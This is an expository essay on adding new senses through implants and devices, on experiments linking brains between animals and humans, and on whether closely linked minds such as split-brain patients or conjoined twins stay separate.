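An implant can bypass the sense organs. Thomson, Carra and Nicolelis (2013), in *Perceiving invisible light through a somatosensory cortical prosthesis*, first taught six adult rats to get water from whichever of three ports had a visible light on. They then fixed an infrared detector to each rat's head and connected it to electrodes in the part of the touch cortex that handles the whiskers. Stronger infrared made the electrodes pulse faster, up to 400 times a second, and the rate updated every 50 milliseconds.

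At first the rats sometimes scratched their faces, as if something had touched them. Later they swept their heads from side to side to locate the source. On average they took 26 days to choose the right port more than 70% of the time, and they eventually reached 93%. When the researchers left the infrared light on but turned off the stimulation, two rats' scores fell from 69% to 8%, so the rats were not seeing the light with their eyes. Scores also fell when the pulses signalled only that infrared was present, not how strong it was.

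Rats learned much faster with four detectors around the head. In *Embedding a Panoramic Representation of Infrared Light* (2016), Hartmann and colleagues connected each detector to a different part of the touch cortex, and the rats learned in under four days. They learned faster when the layout of the infrared signals matched that of the whiskers. Neuronline's *Augmenting the Senses* reports that trained rats turned the wrong way when the team swapped the left and right detectors, but adjusted within a day or two.

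*Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function* (Thomson, Zea and colleagues, 2017) compared the touch cortex with the visual cortex. The table gives the average time rats took to reach 85% accuracy. The single-detector figure covers four of the rats from 2013.

| Where the signal entered | Detectors | Earlier practice with visible light | Days to reach 85% |
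|---|---|---|---|
| Touch cortex | 1 | Yes | 22.3 |
| Touch cortex | 4 | Yes | 3.8 |
| Visual cortex | 4 | Yes | 1.3 |
| Touch cortex | 4 | No | 4.3 |
| Visual cortex | 4 | No | 4.0 |

Although infrared is a form of light, the visual cortex had a clear advantage only in rats that had already done the same task with visible light. Without that practice, the two brain areas did about equally well, although each of those groups contained only three rats. A well-designed code and relevant practice seem to have mattered more than the choice of area.

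The new signal did not obviously displace touch. In the 2013 experiment, 83% of the 76 neurons recorded in the touch cortex still responded to the whiskers after months of stimulation, and only one responded to the implant alone. In the 2017 study, eight rats used their whiskers to judge whether a gap was wide or narrow, and four of them also used the infrared implant every day. The researchers trimmed all the whiskers except those linked to the implanted area, so the rats could not rely on unaffected ones. The four rats that used the implant did about as well as the other four.

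The test had four rats in each group, so it could have missed a modest loss of touch. Thomson and colleagues also cite a study in which repeatedly stimulating monkeys' visual cortex made the monkeys worse at detecting visual signals. Over longer periods the electrodes themselves can do harm, as the loss of sight in monkeys with vision implants showed.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | What it adds | Learning time | Intervention | Main limit |
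|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrating belt | Direction of north | Weeks of practice in people | None | Occupies part of the skin and carries a simple signal |
| New pigment in cones | An extra dimension of colour | Months between treatment and the test in monkeys | Injection of a virus under the retina | Probably permanent, and nobody has tried a fourth type in people |
| Infrared contact lenses | Near-infrared patterns | Probably little, since they appear as visible light | None | Needs a strong infrared source |
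| Control of single cones | Colours outside the normal range | Little | Laser equipment and a fixed gaze | A tiny patch of vision |
| Electrodes in the cortex | Infrared in rats, and in principle anything a sensor can detect | 1 to 26 days in rats | Brain surgery | Tissue damage and electrodes that wear out |

For a healthy person, the skin and eyes are much better places to start than the cortex. The rats' implants used at most four stimulation channels, while the belt has 30 positions and can be taken off at night. An implant would leave the skin free, but it would still use the part of the brain that handles touch or sight. Implants would be most useful for people who have lost the normal sensory pathway. For example, someone blind from damage to the visual cortex might one day receive visual information through the touch cortex.

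### New experience or new information

Olo gave people an experience that ordinary light cannot produce, but it carried no information about their surroundings. The infrared lenses, by contrast, give people information that they could not otherwise get. They show it in familiar colours, so a wearer could mistake infrared that the lens has turned green for real green light.

The belt and the rats' implants are harder to classify. Thomson and colleagues could not tell whether their trained rats had a new kind of experience or had only learned that a feeling in the whiskers meant infrared. In the comments on Thomson's blog post *I can feel the light!*, a reader suggested training rats to recognise a coded pattern of infrared flashes, then showing them the same code in visible light. If they understood it at once, they might be perceiving infrared as something like light. Thomson replied that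 a simple version of this test would be misleading, because trained rats already know how to get water from the ports. Even a better version would show only that rats could transfer what they had learned from one signal to another, as people do when they recognise the same rhythm by ear and by touch without confusing the two senses.

People can at least describe what they perceive. The same discussion mentions blind users of The vOICe, software that turns camera images into sound. Some users who lost their sight late in life report something like seeing light. People born blind apparently do not, although one woman said she could "see" her hand reaching for a crochet hook on the floor. Late-blind users may be drawing on visual memories, but nobody would have memories to draw on for a sense that no human has had.

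König and colleagues discuss two ways of interpreting such reports. One compares sensory substitution to reading. A fluent reader grasps the meaning without attending to the shapes of the letters, but still sees them. Similarly, a belt wearer may have learned to read vibrations while still feeling them as touch. The other is the sensorimotor theory of philosopher Alva Noë and psychologist Kevin O'Regan, which holds that perceiving consists in mastering how sensory signals change as one moves. On this theory, seeing differs from touching partly because closing one's eyes or walking round an object affects visual and tactile signals differently. The belt's signal has its own pattern of changes, so learning it could produce a new way of perceiving.

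The belt results fit the sensorimotor theory, but they fit the comparison with reading almost as well, since skilled readers also stop noticing the letters. Better tests are possible:

- To test for new information in colour vision, researchers could ask whether a person needs four adjustable lights to match every colour, where people with normal vision need three.
- To test whether a sense of north has become separate from touch, they could add irrelevant vibrations at the waist. If the wearer still relied on an ordinary feeling of touch, these should interfere with it badly.
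- To test for a shared new experience, they could ask users who had never met to judge which signals felt alike. Close agreement that the physical pattern of vibration could not explain would be better evidence than one person's enthusiasm.

None of these would prove what an experience is like, but they could rule out simpler explanations. The distinction between a new experience and information alone also matters to anyone deciding whether to get an implant. Bostrom's case for new senses rests largely on experiences that people cannot now imagine. If an infrared implant provided only information, a screen could provide it without surgery.

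### How many senses a person could add

Adults can learn new signals, but nobody knows how many they could use at once. In 2017 Thomson's team trained rats to choose the port with both visible and infrared light and ignore ports with only one. The first three rats struggled. After the researchers enlarged the chamber and made the detectors less sensitive, another three chose correctly 85% of the time within about four sessions. The rats did equally well whether the infrared signal went to the visual cortex or the touch cortex, so sharing the visual cortex with sight did not seem to cause much interference. However, the experiment tested only one added sense and one simple decision.

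Age probably affects how well people adapt to a new sense. König and colleagues cite studies of blind people suggesting that the brain reorganises more readily before about age 12 to 16, and they expect training with the belt to have stronger effects in childhood. Adults may just need longer, since wearers' ratings of their spatial perception were still rising after seven weeks, and some blind users of substitution devices report changes after years of daily practice.

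Attention may limit the use of added senses more than plasticity does. Hartmann and colleagues found that the same electrical pulses produced widespread activity in rats' touch cortex during the infrared task but suppressed activity there when the rats were doing something unrelated. The brain evidently treats the same input differently depending on whether it is useful at the time. A person with ten added senses might therefore ignore most of them most of the time, as people ignore the feeling of their clothes.

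The best candidates for new senses are signals that people can use without paying them much attention. If the compass belt vibrates at one of 30 points, each reading carries at most about 5 bits, and it changes only when the wearer turns. Some wearers came to use it without thinking about it. A live feed of radio traffic would be harder to use because the wearer would have to interpret it, and people can deliberately act on only about 10 bits per second. More capable AI could help by choosing which signals to pass on, so that the same channel could show the way home at one moment and warn of a gas leak the next. The wearer would then depend on the AI to judge what deserved attention.

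### Growing a sense organ

Some animals have organs for detecting heat. *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* describes how pit vipers, boas and pythons use an ion channel called TRPA1, a protein that opens when it warms up and lets charged particles into nerve cells. Vampire bats use a related channel in the nose. According to the review, the leading strategies for human infrared vision use engineered materials rather than transferring such a channel.

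The channel would be only one part of the organ. A snake's pit holds a thin membrane that warms quickly, and the pit's opening limits which part of the membrane receives heat from each direction. A human version would need a similar structure, a blood supply and nerve fibres that reached the brain in an orderly layout. It would also have to stay cool enough that the person's own body heat didn't constantly trigger it. Vampire bats show that this is possible in a warm-blooded animal, but evolved genes direct the organ's growth as the bat develops.

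Modifying existing cells would be easier, since they are already connected to the brain. *Recent advances in photothermal nanomaterials for ophthalmic applications* describes an experiment that combined heat-sensitive channels with gold nanorods, which warm up when they absorb infrared light. This made cones in blind mice respond to near-infrared light, and it also worked in retinas from dead human donors.

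An entirely new organ would have to connect to a brain that had developed without it. When researchers redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that area took on many features of visual cortex and the animals could use it to see. This is encouraging evidence of what cortex can learn, but it comes from newborns whose eyes were already complete. In an adult, new nerve fibres would have to grow a long way through mature tissue to the right targets, and the person would then have to learn what the signals meant.

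## Sending signals from one brain to another

A brain-to-brain interface joins a device that reads one brain to a device that stimulates another. Researchers have built such links between rats, between mice and between people. The human links have carried little more than a yes or a no at a time, and each answer has taken many seconds.

### The chain from sender to receiver

A link has four steps. A decoder detects something in the sender's brain activity, such as whether she is imagining a hand movement. A computer turns that into a message and transmits it. A second device stimulates the receiver's brain according to the message, and the receiver then has to interpret the result. Transmission is the easy step, since the internet can carry the message in a fraction of a second. The slower of the two brain interfaces sets the speed:

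link rate ≤ the smaller of the reading rate and the writing rate

Errors also build up along the chain. Suppose the message is a yes or a no, the decoder reads it correctly with probability a, and the stimulation delivers it correctly with probability b. The right answer arrives if both steps work, or if both fail and the errors cancel out:

p = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two steps that are each 95% accurate therefore make a link that is about 90% accurate.

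So far, interpreting the signals has mostly depended on a code the experimenters chose beforehand, such as "a flash means yes". *Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface* notes that earlier links involving people connected brain areas or senses that do not correspond. For example, one person's imagined movement might become a spot of light for another.

### Linked rats and mice

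In *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information* (2013), Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues linked the brains of pairs of rats. The sending rat saw a light above one of two levers and pressed that lever for water. Electrodes recorded activity in its motor cortex, and a computer compared this activity with the rat's average pattern for one of the levers. The computer used the result to set how many electrical pulses to deliver to the receiving rat's motor cortex. A long train of pulses meant one lever and a single pulse meant the other.

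The receiving rats chose the correct lever 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 96% for the senders. In a second task the sender judged the width of a gap with its whiskers, and the receivers got 62% right. They did equally well when the sender was in Brazil and the receiver in North Carolina. When the team disconnected the stimulator, the receivers' accuracy fell to chance, so they had been using its pulses.

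Critics objected that the receivers had learned what the pulses meant before being linked to another rat. Scientific American's *Bringing on the Borg rats?* notes that the same pulses could have come from a computer, and that each group had only two to five animals. The receivers had scored 79% in training without a partner, so linking them to another brain made the signal worse. Neuroscientists quoted in Cossins's *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Rats* dismissed the team's suggestion that linked brains could become an "organic computer". The experiment showed that live recordings from one animal could guide another, but the recordings conveyed only which lever to press.

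A better test would send a signal to an animal that had not already learned the code. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* describes another rat experiment, by Deadwyler and colleagues, that came closer to this. They recorded activity in the hippocampus of trained rats during a short-term memory task, then stimulated untrained rats with the recorded activity, and the untrained rats' performance improved. This doesn't prove that a memory was transferred, because the stimulation may have helped the untrained rats form their own memories.

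Andrew Schwartz, another researcher in the field, had a different complaint about the 2013 study. He said that a link of real interest would send a continuous range of values, according to Scientific American's *Brain to Brain*. A later link between mice did this by recording neurons that control walking speed in one mouse and using light to stimulate the same type of neuron in another. Laser Focus World's *Optical tools open windows to the brain* reports that in 14 pairs, the second mouse walked with the same timing and speed profile as the first. The link's developers estimate that it carried information at least 100 times faster than links that read the sender's brain by EEG, which records from the scalp.

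The mouse link needed genetically altered neurons and optical fibres in the brain. It also relied on a type of cell that evolved to do the same job in both mice. No known cell type corresponds to a thought as specific as disagreeing with the second half of an argument.

### Words, movements and a game

Two teams published brain-to-brain links between humans in 2014, and each called its own the first. *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* (Grau, Ginhoux et al., 2014) describes sending the words "hola" and "ciao" from India to France. The sender imagined moving the hands for a 1 and the feet for a 0, and EEG picked up the difference. A computer emailed each digit to Strasbourg, where a robot held a magnetic coil over the receiver's visual cortex. At one angle the coil made the receiver see a flash of light, which meant 1, and when the robot turned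 it by 90 degrees the receiver saw nothing, which meant 0. An eye mask and earplugs kept the receiver from seeing or hearing which way the coil had turned.

Each letter took five digits, so each word took 20. The team sent every word seven times, making 140 digits, and decided each digit by majority vote. In the first transmission, 11% of the digits arrived wrong. At that rate, a single copy of a word would arrive intact only about one time in ten. With seven copies, the chance rises to about 92%, if errors are independent. Reading went wrong 6% of the time and writing 5%, which predicts a combined error of about 10%, close to the 11% measured.

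Both words got through, but at 2 bits a minute each took about 70 minutes. Neither person had to think of a greeting, because a screen showed the sender each digit to encode, in a scrambled order, and the receiver only said whether there had been a flash.

In *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*, Rao, Stocco and colleagues (2014) used one person's imagined hand movement to trigger a real one in another person. The sender watched a computer game and imagined moving the right hand to fire a cannon at a rocket. The receiver sat about a mile away, facing a blank wall and listening to music or an audiobook. When a decoder detected the imagined movement, a magnetic pulse to the receiver's motor cortex jerked the hand upwards, and the hand fell back onto a touchpad that fired the cannon. The receiver's movement ended about two-thirds of a second after the signal left the sender's computer.

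The three pairs hit 83%, 25% and 38% of the rockets. The best pair also mistakenly fired at 38% of the friendly supply planes. Stimulation worked almost every time, and most of the failures came from reading the sender. In the second pair, for example, the sender's EEG looked much the same whether the screen showed a rocket or a plane. The receiver's hand moved fairly reliably when the computer sent a command, but the commands were only weakly related to what the sender wanted.

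The same laboratory later built a version of the game 20 questions, in which one player answered yes or no by looking at one of two flickering lights. In *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind*, each answer could take up to 20 seconds. *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2018) then linked three people at once. Two senders could see a falling block and the gap it had to fill, while the receiver could see only the block. The senders looked at a light flickering 17 times a second for "rotate" or 15 times a second for "do not rotate". The visual cortex follows the flicker, so EEG showed which light each sender was watching. The receiver got a magnetic pulse for each answer, strong enough to make them see a flash for "rotate" and too weak for "do not rotate", then used the same kind of lights to choose whether to rotate the block. The senders could correct a mistake in a second round.

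Five groups played 16 trials each and placed the block correctly 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also made one sender in each group unreliable by falsifying that person's answer in 10 of the 16 trials. Receivers gradually learned to follow the other sender, although they knew the senders' answers only through the flashes. This is the most interesting result, because the receivers were judging their sources as well as detecting a signal. But the EEG detected where the senders were looking, which is much easier than decoding the idea of rotating a block.

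| Experiment | Participants | Message | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pais-Vieira and colleagues, lever task | 3 sending rats, 4 receiving rats | One of two levers | 64% of choices | About 14 seconds for the receiver to respond |
| Grau and colleagues, final tests | 1 sender, 2 receivers | Two four-letter words in binary code | 89% and 96% of digits | 2 bits per minute |
| Rao and colleagues | 3 pairs of people | Fire or do not fire | 83%, 25% and 38% of rockets hit | At most 3 bits per minute |
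| BrainNet | 5 groups of three people | Rotate or do not rotate | 81% of trials | 10 seconds to read each decision |

### How much information arrived

Accuracy can make a link look better than it is, since guessing alone gets half of all yes-or-no answers right. If yes and no are equally likely and errors are equally common in both directions, the information in each answer is

information per answer = 1 − H(p)

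where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the accuracy, and H is the binary entropy, the uncertainty that remains after the answer. A perfect answer carries 1 bit, and a random guess carries none. The rats' 64% accuracy gives only 0.06 bits per choice. BrainNet's 81.25% accuracy gives an H of about 0.70, which leaves 0.30 bits per answer.

Jiang and colleagues do not say how long a whole trial took, but each EEG decision used 10 seconds of data. Counting only those 10 seconds gives

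0.30 bits ÷ 10 seconds = 0.03 bits per second

Speech carries about 39 bits per second, roughly 1,300 times as much as BrainNet. The gap is wider when measured over a full trial, which had two rounds. In each round, the receiver needed another 10 seconds to respond after the senders had finished, so a trial took at least 40 seconds. By that measure, speech is about 5,000 times faster.

The calculation treats the result of a whole trial as one message, even though it came from two senders, one of them deliberately unreliable. This simplification makes little difference, since Jiang and colleagues measured the information shared between the reliable sender and the receiver directly and got 0.336 bits. Even if every answer were perfect and took 10 seconds, the link would carry only 0.1 bits per second, about 390 times less than speech. To compete with talking, a link needs far more than two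 possible messages and must send them much faster.

### Human links since 2020

Transmission rates between people have barely risen since then. *Direct Communication Between Brains*, a systematic review from 2021, found that even the more complex applications transferred binary information. *Mine or Yours?*, from October 2026, described the signals passed between people so far as simple and mostly binary. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a review from January 2026, still uses Grau's experiment and BrainNet as its examples of communication between human brains.

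In some newer work, signals from one person's brain control another person's body without being sent to that person's brain. In *Cortically Interfaced Human Avatar Enables Remote Volitional Grasp and Shared Discriminative Touch* (2025), a participant with severe paralysis used a brain implant to control another person's hand. Decoded commands stimulated the muscles of the other person's arm, and pulses in the participant's touch cortex conveyed how firm an object was. Blindfolded, the participant distinguished objects of different firmness with 64% accuracy. With a second partner, whose arm was also impaired, stimulation of the muscles and spinal cord let the pair pour from a bottle in 94% of attempts. This is much more useful than sending a flash of light to another person's brain.

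The receiving brain can also belong to another species. *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces* describes a person steering two mice at once through EEG, with eight possible commands. Each command could carry up to 3 bits, three times as much as a yes-or-no answer, but the mice only turned left or right.

The company REMspace has claimed that people communicated with each other while dreaming. It used external stimuli to help a sleeper become aware of the dream, according to *Can your brain talk to others while asleep?* (Bentley, 2026). Bentley adds that computers can roughly decode imagined scenes but cannot transfer them into another brain, so for now any message to a sleeper has to go through the ordinary senses.

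Reading signals from the brain is no longer the main obstacle. A speech implant used at home produces text at about 5 bits per second, over 100 times BrainNet's rate. Links between human brains have used scalp recording and magnetic stimulation because implants raise ethical and safety problems, as Jiang and colleagues explain. Rao's team also left at least 20 seconds between magnetic pulses to stay well within safety guidelines, and that wait alone limited the link to 0.05 bits per second.

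Existing implants could probably transmit information faster than BrainNet. In the 2020 experiments that traced letters on the visual cortex, blind participants recognised up to 86 shapes a minute. If that speed held for the whole alphabet, a link from a speech implant to a vision implant could deliver about 17 words a minute, or 1.4 bits per second at 1 bit per letter. That is nearly 50 times BrainNet's rate. Nobody has reported building such a link, and a sighted receiver could read the same words on a phone.

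### Why copying activity would not copy a thought

A link that spelled out words would still be a kind of texting. Rao and colleagues note that a surgeon cannot tell a novice exactly how to move the fingers, and they ask whether information could instead pass between brains "in the form of the neural code, bypassing language altogether". This would be difficult because there is no single neural code for the device to use.

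Some brain areas, such as those for vision and touch, have much the same layout in everyone. A device can therefore target roughly the right place to make someone see a flash or feel a touch, then be adjusted for each person. The detailed patterns that represent concepts are much more individual. Which neurons respond when someone thinks of a dog depends on how the connections in their brain happened to form and on their experiences with dogs. Two brains do not even have the same number of neurons, so their cells cannot all be matched one to one.

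In 2023 Tang, Huth and colleagues built a decoder that used fMRI scans to reconstruct the gist of stories people heard. When they trained it on some people and tested it on another without further adjustment, it did barely better than chance. Playing one person's brain activity into another's brain would presumably fail in the same way. The receiver might feel or see something, but not what the sender had in mind.

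### Finding a shared space

The relations between activity patterns are similar from one brain to another. If one person's pattern for "dog" is more like their pattern for "wolf" than their pattern for "hammer", the same is usually true for someone else. Alignment methods use these relations to translate one person's patterns into another's, much as someone could match two unlabelled maps of a country by comparing the distances between towns.

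Haxby and colleagues introduced a method called hyperalignment in 2011, in *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space in Human Ventral Temporal Cortex*. Participants watched the whole of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in an fMRI scanner. Suppose that A is a table of one person's activity, with a row for each moment of the film and a column for each small block of brain tissue, and that B is the same table for someone else. The method looks for the rotation R that makes the following as small as possible:

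‖AR − B‖²

A rotation changes the code by mixing the columns, but it keeps the distances between the patterns for different moments the same. Once the researchers had found the rotations, they could use other people's data to identify which 18-second stretch of the film a participant was watching. They were right about 70% of the time, compared with about 30% when they matched the brains by anatomy alone.

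Later methods need less data from each new person because they first learn most of what they need from other people. *MindEye2* (Scotti and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructs the pictures people are looking at from their brain scans, was trained on seven people. A simple mapping then converted a new person's scans into the representation shared by those seven. One hour of scanning was enough for recognisable reconstructions, whereas the full dataset had up to 40 hours per person.

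Tang and Huth did something similar for language in *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2025). Their earlier decoder needed about 16 hours of scans from each user. This time they trained it on other people and aligned it to a new person with about an hour of scans. It worked even when the new person only watched silent films during those scans, which suggests that the brain represents some meanings similarly whether they arrive as words or pictures. The output was often a loose paraphrase, so an hour of scans lets the decoder recover the topic of a story more reliably than its wording.

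The shared space can also come from a language model. In *A shared model-based linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain in natural conversations*, Zada and colleagues (2024) used electrodes on the brains of five pairs of epilepsy patients to record their brain activity as they talked to each other. A language model turned each word and its context into a long list of numbers, which predicted activity in both brains. The pattern for a word appeared in the speaker's brain shortly before the word was spoken and in the listener's shortly after. Despite the paper's title, the patients communicated through ordinary speech, and the experiment only identified a code that a future link between brains might use.

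All these results come from reading brain activity, and nobody has yet used a shared space to write a concept into a second brain. Even if we knew where "dog" belongs in the receiver's scans, we would not know which neurons to stimulate, because each block in an fMRI scan averages hundreds of thousands of them. Current electrodes also excite nearby neurons together. Superintelligence might learn to translate between two brains from much less data, and finer stimulation might write the result into the receiver's brain. But alignment can only match things that both brains represent, so it could not send a concept that the receiver has never learned.

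### What different messages would require

Words are the easiest kind of thought to send, because the sender and receiver already share a language. Reading attempted speech from brain activity works well in some patients. The link could then produce letters or sounds, which the receiver would interpret in the normal way. Sending the meaning directly would be much harder, and for most messages the benefit to the receiver is unclear.

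Touch may be the next easiest. A touch on one person's index finger clearly corresponds to a touch on another's, so the device would need to match the place, strength and timing. Sensors on the sender's skin could measure all three without reading the brain. The receiver would have to confirm where they felt the sensation from each electrode, as patients with artificial touch already do.

Sending images would require far more detail. Brain scans can be used to roughly reconstruct a picture someone is looking at, but an imagined picture produces a weaker signal. The receiver's implant could show the decoded picture as a few hundred spots of light at best, so a healthy receiver would be better off viewing it on a screen.

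Grau and colleagues suggest that future work might transmit emotions. Stimulation deep in the brain can already change mood, so a crude link could make one person calmer when another relaxed. But an emotion is usually about something. Fear of losing a job is different from fear of a dog, and sending the fear alone would leave the receiver frightened without knowing why. The link would also have to convey what the sender was afraid of, and even then the two people could compare how it felt only by describing it.

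Sending a whole train of thought would combine all these problems. The device would have to track which idea led to which, what the sender was assuming, and which possibilities she had considered and dropped. The receiver would already be thinking too, so the incoming thoughts would have to join or interrupt the receiver's own. The amount of data may be a minor issue, since deliberate thought seems to run at roughly 10 bits per second. Most of the difficulty would come from what the sender already knows and so leaves unsaid. A chess player who thinks "the bishop is bad" relies on years of games to know what that means, and a receiver who lacked that experience would get the conclusion but not the reasons for it.

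## Whether closely linked minds would stay separate

A link that carries words or flashes of light leaves two people as separate as a phone call does, but a link with millions of connections might make them less separate. A thick bundle of fibres already joins the two halves of every ordinary brain, and a person normally has one stream of experience rather than two. If a superintelligence could build a similar bundle between two brains, it is unclear whether there would still be two people. Nobody has tried it, but surgeons have cut the natural bundle in some epilepsy patients, and one pair of conjoined twins was born with a bridge between their brains.

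### Dividing one brain

The corpus callosum, the bundle that connects the brain's two hemispheres, contains 200 to 250 million fibres. Surgeons occasionally cut it to stop severe seizures from spreading. Each hemisphere deals mainly with the opposite side of the view and the opposite hand, and the left one usually controls speech. Researchers can therefore give information to one hemisphere and check whether the other can use it.

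*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reviews what patients can and cannot do after this surgery. When the word "Texas" appeared on the left of one patient's view, his left hand drew a cowboy hat, but he could not explain why. This looks like two minds, one of which cannot talk. Yet patients behave normally in daily life and say they feel unchanged. They can detect and locate a flash anywhere in view, and report it aloud or with either hand. Most cannot tell whether two shapes on opposite sides of their view match, but they can tell whether two lines on opposite sides would meet if extended.

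There are three main explanations for this remaining unity. Deeper connections between the hemispheres survive the surgery, each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side, and one hemisphere can pass information to the other through tiny movements of the eyes or face. Any of these could help two minds cooperate or help one mind cope with divided information, so behaviour alone has not settled how many minds there are.

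More recent tests suggest that a small part of the bundle can transfer information between the hemispheres as well as the whole. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared three patients whose bundle had been completely cut in surgery with one, BT, who kept about a centimetre at the back. The table shows how often each patient succeeded at tasks that required this transfer.

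| Task | BT (about 1 cm left) | NR (fully cut) | TJ (fully cut) | LJ (fully cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appeared on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| Say whether both sides showed the same number | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | Not tested | 2 of 4 |
| Feel a touch on one hand and show the place on the other | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

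TJ said she felt nothing when researchers put an object in her left hand, yet she could use her left thumb to point to where someone had touched the fingers of that hand. BT showed no such division. All four patients kept the deeper connections between the hemispheres, so those alone cannot explain his success. Brain scans reported in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* also support the idea that a small remnant of the callosal fibers is enough to integrate the hemispheres.

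BT is only one person, and the researchers tested him about six years after surgery, so his brain may have rerouted its signals by then. Bekir and colleagues suggest that the brain may need a minimum number of fibres to reorganise. Michael Miller, who worked on both studies, says in *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) that it is still an open question whether unified consciousness needs a critical number of fibres.

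The larger dispute, over how many minds a patient has after surgery, is also unresolved. *Hemispheric disparity theory*, a paper from May 2026, describes it as three claims that cannot all be true: one integrated brain gives each person one mind, surgery produces two separate experiences, and patients' experience remains largely unified. De Haan and colleagues also mention less familiar answers, such as two minds that share some experiences, or a fractional number of minds.

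In one proposed test, a patient would silently choose among four options by imagining something different for each, and a brain scanner would read the choice from each hemisphere. Two minds choosing independently at random would agree about a quarter of the time. But two minds with the same past might have the same favourites, so researchers would need options that nobody had a reason to prefer.

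### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan are Canadian twins, born in 2006 and conjoined at the head. The New York Times' *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind* reports that brain images show a thin line between their brains, which their neurosurgeon called a "thalamic bridge". The thalamus relays signals from every sense except smell, so a connection there could plausibly carry sensations from one twin to the other.

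The twins' anatomy is better established than their abilities. Cochrane (2020), in *A Case of Shared Consciousness*, found no thorough first-hand scientific report, so relied mainly on documentaries and newspaper articles. The family's accounts in Maclean's are also anecdotal.

| Reported ability | Where the report comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each twin can move some of the other's limbs | Film of the twins, and brain scans mentioned in a documentary | No published study gives the scan results |
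| One can report what the other sees while her own eyes are covered | Informal tests on film | Sounds, movements or hints from adults might help |
| Each can tell where someone is touching the other | Informal tests and their mother's account | A touch might cause movements that both can feel |
| One can taste what the other eats | Family anecdotes | Cochrane and Maclean's disagree about which twin likes ketchup |
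| They can talk to each other silently | The twins' own reports and their family's | Nobody has tested it, and their mother said it became less reliable after a seizure |

Cochrane suggests asking the twins to agree silently on a number from 1 to 1,000 and say it at the same moment. If both picked at random, they would match three times in a row only once in a billion attempts. But sisters may well like the same numbers, so a better test would be to show one twin a random number and ask the other to name it. In 2024, Zohny and Savulescu still knew of no test of the silent conversations, according to their paper *When Two Become One*.

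### One shared experience or two copies

Even a perfect test would show only that information crosses the bridge. Cochrane considers it unlikely that the twins have one fully unified consciousness. He relies on cases where one twin believes she can do something the other cannot, such as move a particular leg, which suggests that each has her own sense of control. He argues that their different preferences do not settle the matter, and neither does the fact that one can sleep while the other is awake. If their consciousness is not fully unified, they may share a single experience when both feel a touch on Krista's cheek, or each brain may produce its own.

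In an article for Oxford University Press's blog, William Hirstein argues that two brains could be connected so that their owners share a single conscious state, which he calls "mindmelding". The two people could still have separate selves, because one might enjoy the shared sensation while the other disliked it. This fits one of the twins' accidents, in which Tatiana hurt herself sledging and Krista said that she felt it but that it didn't hurt.

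Sharing experiences would make the unity of experience work in an unfamiliar way. The touch on Krista's cheek could be part of one experience with her feeling of moving her arm, and part of another with Tatiana's feeling of moving her own arm. Yet neither twin would experience both movements together.

Cochrane argues that the brain has no single place where everything comes together to become conscious, so each part of an experience probably occurs where the brain processes it. Some processing of pain takes place in or before the thalamus. If Krista is hurt, that processing happens in her brain before the signal reaches Tatiana, so Cochrane concludes that both twins have access to the same part of the pain.

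The argument depends mainly on its first step. On some theories, early processing becomes conscious only through wider activity in the brain, and each twin would have her own version of that activity. Cochrane replies that wider activity could make the pain conscious without moving or copying it, and that copying would be wasteful. But each twin has her own cortex, so some duplication would not be surprising. The argument makes sharing plausible, but Cochrane's verdict of "most likely" seems too strong.

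No report from the twins could settle whether they share one experience of pain or have two matching ones, because they would say the same things in either case. In principle, researchers could change the quality of the pain for one twin and see whether it had to change for the other, but they cannot control neurons that precisely.

### When two minds might become one

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, compare joining two brains to split-brain surgery in reverse. If cutting the fibres between a brain's hemispheres produces two minds, adding enough connections between two brains might merge their minds into one. They estimate that this would take at least millions of connections. Implants have about a thousand electrodes, and at the pace neural recording has historically improved, reaching a million would take another 74 years. Superintelligence might shorten that, but it would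 also have to solve the harder problem of stimulating individual neurons.

Merging would also require learning. Sotala and Valpola suggest that areas of the cortex compete over what to represent, and that signals from other areas influence the outcome. With enough connections, activity in one brain could influence this competition in the other, so that both came to focus on the same thing. The new signals would mean nothing at first. They propose connecting people through an "exocortex", an artificial extension of each brain, and expect it to take at least days, and more likely months or years, to integrate with its owner's brain.

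The comparison with split-brain surgery has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that the surgery creates two minds, which is still disputed. Second, the hemispheres have developed together since before birth, whereas two adults would have different memories and no common neural code. A centimetre of fibres may have been enough to keep BT's mind unified, but joining two separate minds could take much more.

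Integrated information theory, or IIT, predicts where the change would happen. It uses Φ (phi) to measure how far a system's information depends on its parts working together. In the model in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, cutting the connections between two hemispheres replaces one conscious system with two. Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch also predict the reverse. Two linked brains would become one consciousness when

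Φ(both brains together) > the larger of Φ(first brain) and Φ(second brain)

Suppose each brain has a Φ of 10, in invented units. If a sparse link gives the pair a Φ of 3, there are two minds, but if more connections raise it to 10.1, there is only one. A small improvement to the link could therefore suddenly end two people's separate consciousness, perhaps at a moment neither of them chose.

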